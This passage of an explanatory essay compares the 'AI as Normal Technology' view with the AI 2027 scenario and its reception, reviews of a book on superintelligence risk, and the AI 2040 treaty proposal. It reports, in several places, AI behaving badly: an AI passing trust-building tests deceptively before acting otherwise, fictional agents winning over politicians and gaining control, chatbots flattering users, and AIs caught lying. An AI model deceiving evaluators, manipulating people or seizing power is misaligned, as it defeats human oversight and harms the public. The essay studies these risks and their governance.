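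Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. People would lose control only if a capable AI acquired power and then used it against them. Those who fear superintelligence mostly expect AI to acquire that power, so they work on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from acquiring the power. For example, an AI could be brilliant at finance but have no permission to move money.

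The methods come from ordinary engineering. Companies can give each system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, audit it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. People would spend a growing share of their work supervising AI in these ways. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage this, since a poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been careful and done well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

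But a car crash is easy to see and easy to blame on the manufacturer. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a case where this didn't work, because the harms were hard to trace to any one product and regulators were slow. AI 2027's Agent-4 would be a harder case still, since the evidence against it is ambiguous. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an AI has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. This would catch a robot that shoplifts when someone sends it to buy paperclips, but an AI that recognised the tests could behave well until it had passed them. They call such deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AIs to help. That is a reason for hope, but safety would then depend on unfinished work.

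They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, most of the AI 2027 plot is unaffected. Agent-5 wins over politicians with advice that helps them, so they have little reason to resist. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it needs a separate analysis. But in AI 2027's race ending, both armies help to hand over control.

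### A laboratory doesn't have to wait

The AI Futures Project's main reply is that hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt AI, but an AI company can start using a new model the day it finishes training. AI companies face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and their own research is the first thing they want to speed up. The group's scenario requires adoption only by AI companies, the government and the military. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has probably doubled suggests that an AI laboratory can indeed adopt AI quickly.

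Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important limits lie outside the laboratory. An AI that improves its own design still needs data from the real world and needs people to give it access and authority. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became better than any human at chess after hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but their development has taken more than two decades because each round of practice puts people at risk.

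The AI Futures Project responds that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so much of the delay comes from how inefficiently AI learns, which better research could fix. This is a good answer about driving, but it works less well for drug trials, where doctors have to wait to see what happens to the patients, however quickly an AI learns from the results.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improving AI is not a crux for them, because those outside limits would remain. This is hard to reconcile with a footnote in the same guide, where they accept that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves self-improvement. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. So whether AI can automate AI research matters a great deal to their view as well.

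Other critics think the word "normal" understates what is coming. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people, the critic included, would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that normal technologies can be disruptive and unpredictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made their point clearly enough. They call their thesis almost tautological because it says that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove the much bolder prediction that the effects will take decades.

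### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the dangers to come mostly from how people use AI, so they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. This means helping hospitals and power grids find and fix security flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, protecting whistleblowers and funding research on risks. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the techniques are widely known, and that a defence based on keeping AI scarce fails as soon as somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

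Most of these measures would help no matter who is right about superintelligence, but the two views conflict over open models. Making powerful AI widely available gives defenders better tools and prevents a few companies from controlling it, but it would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this but still cautiously favour open models, and they ask governments to be ready to change course.

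Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about safety, and supported extraordinary government action against risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, so slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse and could make things worse if defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers. They argue instead from the record of earlier technologies. When computer worms spread across the internet, people responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws rather than restricting access to computers.

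They estimate that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions gain little time unless governments make them much harsher. But a few months could be valuable if defenders used them well, and the authors accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, and that the American government is bad at this.

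### What the two sides agreed on

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of AI 2027 and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published that November, presents the results. Its co-authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen.

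They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the decade. It could move to new tasks as easily as people do, so there would be no reason to expect workers to stay ahead of it. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would still look much the same early that year.

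A year later, some of their expectations have met evidence:

- They expected that AI before strong AGI would be unable to work alone for long periods. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 working on loosely defined engineering problems for days and directing hundreds of other agents. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had spent a day on a change to the payments company Stripe's code that would have taken a team more than two months. For software, this expectation has failed.
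- They thought AI might outscore the best human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the hardest tests they named, so this still looks plausible.
- They didn't expect AI to discover new science independently by early 2029. Fable 5.2 can already devise new analytical methods for difficult physics calculations, which makes this look too cautious.
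- They said AI might still be unreliable at errands such as booking a flight at the end of 2029. Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of computer use, which leaves plenty of room for failure. A travel agent who got one booking in ten wrong would soon lose customers.

The shared date for strong AGI has held up worst, because half of the people who agreed on it no longer seem to believe it. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasts were much earlier. The agreement was possible partly because the forecasters had just moved their dates later.

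Narayanan and Kapoor had deeper disagreements with the AI 2027 authors from the start. They think strong AGI could come only from long experience in the real world, and that people will outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 authors expect strong AGI to follow quickly once AI automates AI research. Both sides say AI misalignment is an unsolved problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on other controls, which the AI 2027 authors expect to fail against an AI much more capable than people.

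The two sides agreed more easily on policy. They wanted AI companies to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They opposed giving current AIs control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to Thompson, the federal government had taken no concrete action on shared proposals such as transparency and auditing as of May 2026.

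## How the press and politicians presented the dispute

Kapoor and the AI 2027 authors agreed on enough to write an article together. But in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025), Sigal Samuel compares the normal technology view with a more extreme opposing view and finds it hard even to keep both in mind at once. Samuel likens this to the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck, but never both at the same time.

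Samuel contrasts the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with the view that AI is a big deal of a familiar kind, and that safety research and the right regulations will prevent anything truly catastrophic. Yudkowsky has put the odds that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel they were "above 95 percent". Soares objects to the word "risk", arguing that people in a car heading for a cliff would shout at the driver to stop, not discuss "gravity risk". Both men want all work on superintelligence to end, and would support bombing data centres if necessary.

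Their case, as Samuel presents it, starts from the fact that companies grow AI instead of building it. Unlike a television, whose designers know what each part does, a language model comes out of training on huge amounts of text, and nobody understands exactly how the resulting numbers let it solve problems. That makes bad behaviour hard to prevent. Some chatbots have flattered users into believing they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. No one trained them to do this, and they kept flattering people after the companies tried to stop it.

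Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can accept all of this and call it a product defect, like a hospital tool's failure to detect most cases of sepsis. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same chatbots as an early sign that developers can't choose what an AI ends up wanting. The example shows that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for. That is far from showing that AI will cause extinction, and the chatbots can't show whether the problem gets better or worse as AI becomes more capable.

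Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument. This dispute was harder, which seemed to be a clue that the two sides were two worldviews. A worldview, in Samuel's sense, consists of foundational assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. Because these parts interlock, a reader can find the whole story plausible and miss a faulty assumption or a value they don't share. Samuel therefore proposes to examine the parts of both stories separately and then ask whether people need a different story.

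### What evidence could settle

The definition is useful, but it doesn't fully support the headline, since a worldview can contain arguments. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's case depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. All three concern what would happen rather than what people ought to want.

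Yudkowsky's values are closer to those of the AI companies than the book's title suggests. He originally wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence. He still thinks aligning it is possible in principle, and that humanity will need it to settle another solar system before the sun dies.

People's values matter more when the risk is lower. If the risk is 95%, as Soares estimates, almost anyone who cares about staying alive would want to stop. One person might accept a 1% risk for the sake of curing cancer while another refused, and no experiment could show which of them was right. Most of the disagreement between Soares and the other camp is therefore about whether his estimate is correct. The dispute over bombing data centres is partly an exception, because people who agree on the estimate could still disagree about whether to risk a war.

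*More Was Possible*, another review, published in Asterisk, says the book's policies also follow from factual beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares want draconian monitoring of chips because they expect a single superintelligence that no other system can watch or counter. They also expect it to be able to improve its own code so well that its computing power hardly matters. Someone who expects many competing AIs, all short of chips, could share their fear of extinction and still want quite different laws.

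The Argument, the magazine Piper moved to, ran a review that takes nearly the opposite approach to Samuel's. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that when a book predicts everyone's death, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. That seems right, because showing that a claim belongs to a worldview gives no reason to think it false.

Still, Samuel has a point that evidence will be slow to settle the dispute. Kapoor and the AI 2027 authors found that they expected much the same near future, so several years of events could fit both views. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Erdil and two colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes things harder. They complain that it never lays out its premises cleanly. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable.

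AI 2027 is also a story, but it has dates and numbers that people can check. It fits neither of Samuel's two pictures well. The *Asterisk* reviewer points out, in a comment on the reply *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that humanity fails in AI 2027 for plausible human reasons and that someone in the same position could have succeeded. The committee votes 6–4, and two votes the other way would have changed the ending. Yudkowsky and Soares leave much less room for a different outcome.

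### How AI 2027 reached the public

About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. By August 2026, its readership was in the millions, according to the introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Neither figure measures how many people read through to an ending.

Newspapers covered AI 2027 at once. The day after its publication, a columnist in The Star called it, in effect, rigorously researched science fiction. The columnist grouped it with other ambitious documents from the AI world, such as an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and *Situational Awareness*, a report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that circulated widely in policy circles.

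The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo in May 2025 for a podcast titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Douthat was more sceptical about the timeline than about the ultimate outcome. Years of writing about subjects such as zoning had taught him that factories need land and supply chains, which people control. He guessed that it would take five to ten years to get from an AI designing the best robot plumber to factories making large numbers of them. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster, because governments would set up special zones without red tape. He thought a president would find the zones hard to refuse if told that the work would take one year without regulations and ten years with them, while China pressed ahead.

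This makes the speed of the physical build-up depend on politicians as well as engineers. Douthat doubted that politicians would act in time to make AI safe. He said they are bad at regulating against problems they haven't yet experienced, so people who want a slowdown might have to root for a smaller disaster. Kokotajlo wouldn't hope for one. He thought that AIs caught lying today were already a useful small-scale warning, though not one that would spur a government to act.

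Much of the interview was also about a danger that has little to do with misalignment. If AIs do all the work and fighting, rulers no longer depend on the public for wealth or soldiers. Kokotajlo expected one to three "armies" of superintelligences, each obeying whoever owned it. He wanted checks like those that prevent American commanders from using the military to run the country. At a minimum, he wanted Congress to be able to see what values the AIs have and what they are doing.

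Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027, and this soon became the best-known fact about its reception. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, wrote that Vance "claims to have read it". A year later, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported as fact that he had. Vance's reading is evidence that the forecast reached the White House, but not that it affected policy, and a reader could finish it wanting either to sign a treaty with China or to beat China.

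In China, several summaries appeared within days, and many of them left out the parts about China. The technology outlet 新智元 published one less than a day after the launch, with a timeline that omitted everything to do with China, including the theft of Agent-2. Sina Finance and the news site The Paper both carried it. Someone posted part of a long interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander to the video site Bilibili, with Chinese subtitles, but stopped before the sections on the race with China and misalignment. However, a blogger who called the forecast science fiction discussed the theft and even Taiwan. The AI 2027 website stayed accessible in China without special software, so the writers and editors may have been censoring themselves.

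Few people saw most of these posts. One video had 105 views and the science fiction post had 24. The exception was a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which had about 155,000 views. Many people there objected to China's role as the villain, and a few wanted their own government to take a harder line with the United States.

The only public evidence of the two Vox articles' influence is reposts and summaries. Vance's remark was about AI 2027, and the million visits were to its website, so neither is evidence of what Piper's or Samuel's article achieved.

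### Three ways of introducing the same forecast

Piper's article in Vox starts with what AI could already do and asks the reader to imagine the same pace for a few more years, which makes AI 2027 feel like an extension of familiar events. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, asks "How realistic is it?" in his title and treats the scenario as a chain of longshots. If eight things each have a 5% chance and all must happen, the combined chance is about one in 26 billion. Marcus concludes that an asteroid is vastly more likely to hit him than the scenario is to happen.

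The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumptions. Marcus chose a 5% probability for each event as an illustration, called it generous, and assumed that the eight events were independent. They aren't, because an AI that programs brilliantly makes the next advance in AI more likely. With a probability of 70% for each event, the same calculation gives about 6%.

Marcus has a better point about how vivid details affect readers. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, such details led people to judge a description more probable, even though adding details can never make it so. AI 2027 has a troubled president, a leaked memo and interactive graphs. Marcus also noticed that an appendix on superhuman coding is far more cautious than the story. All three of its forecasts allow for much later dates, and only one gives even a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027.

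His own predictions have a mixed record. He doubted that AI agents would greatly help AI researchers by the end of 2025, and the AI 2027 team's own grading supports him, since the speed-up was far below what the scenario had for that date. But he also expected such agents to remain demonstrations, "still being debugged", for years, and OpenAI's staff were giving them real research tasks well before the end of 2026.

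Ethan Zuckerman writes about AI 2027 mainly to introduce its opponents. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), he sides with Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of change and cites radiology as an example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but the Mayo Clinic now has 55% more of them than it did then, even though it uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology.

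Zuckerman objects to the word "normal". For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answered questions on many subjects with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci blamed hidden instructions from the company, but she had learned of them from Grok, which could have made them up. Zuckerman has programmed for more than 40 years and is used to computers that follow faulty instructions exactly. He finds it abnormal to be unable to tell whether the instructions were real. His complaint about the word is fair, but it barely weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable, because firms may well adopt an unpredictable technology more slowly.

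### Two readings the authors reject

According to Prospect, AI 2027 "predicts" that AI agents will be better than people at virtually every task within two years. Prospect also dated the scenario's biological attack to the mid-2030s instead of 2030. Many people likewise took the forecast as a firm prediction for 2027.

In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note about the most likely year "to prevent misunderstandings", with links to newer forecasts. The site had already described the story as one of many possible futures and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

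The authors share the blame for the misunderstanding, and not only because of the title. In the column in The Star, Kokotajlo predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Six weeks later he told Douthat that his guess was now more like 2028. Few readers will remember the "or so", though it was accurate.

Others read the scenario as advice to race China, because characters who want to press ahead keep citing DeepCent and often prevail. The AI Futures Project says on its site that AI 2027 is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo told Douthat that events like these would be quite bad for humanity, and that the scenario included the arms race to explain why they might happen anyway.

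Marcus's complaint is harder to answer, because he accepts that the authors want to slow the race down but thinks they are speeding it up. He argues that stories about imminent superintelligence help OpenAI and Anthropic raise money, and that a plot about American and Chinese rivalry feeds the worst fears of hawks in both countries. The handful of angry comments on Zhihu fit this worry, but they are weak evidence, and Marcus doesn't point to any investment or policy that AI 2027 brought about. He also writes that the authors never consider working with China. This is too strong, since characters in the story discuss a last-minute treaty, though they dismiss it as extreme and unlikely.

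### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario whose main event is such an agreement. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The six authors, listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, are Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt.

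In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduced, Kokotajlo gave four principles for the deal:

- Buy time by banning intelligence explosions, so that AI research advances at a more regular pace.
- Publish how companies train their AIs and what goes on in their research clusters, while keeping customers' conversations private.
- Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
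- Keep the progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it have to be destroyed, because a new race with ten or a hundred times the computing power would be even faster than the one the deal prevented.

The deal is meant to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), explains that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow every new one. Sales records and the size of data centres would reveal about 98.5% of existing chips, which would go to licensed sites that both countries could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* cites a calculation that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

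That is one reason the plan doesn't last for fifty years. Treaties also break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. So in the scenario, the two countries let AI advance until the mid-2030s, pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and put billions of these AIs to work on alignment in guarded data centres.

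Life still changes quickly during this slowdown. The economy roughly doubles each year, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, and everyone receives a share of the proceeds. People who see AI as normal technology would find this middle period as hard to believe as anything in AI 2027.

China's reasons for signing are fairly convincing, since it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. The United States would be giving up a lead, and Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the story assumes the United States acts wisely while other countries act in their own interests. The plan therefore takes for granted what may be its hardest step. A reader commenting under the announcement raises a related problem, that a government frightened enough to make this deal might simply take over the AI companies.

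Kokotajlo has since told Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argued that Chinese progress largely depends on copying American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the characters in AI 2027 who refuse to pause because DeepCent is two months behind are making a mistake. The argument would fail if Chinese companies could keep up the pace by themselves.

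The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which leaves a 4–17% chance that the plan is adopted and works. He told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably wouldn't listen.
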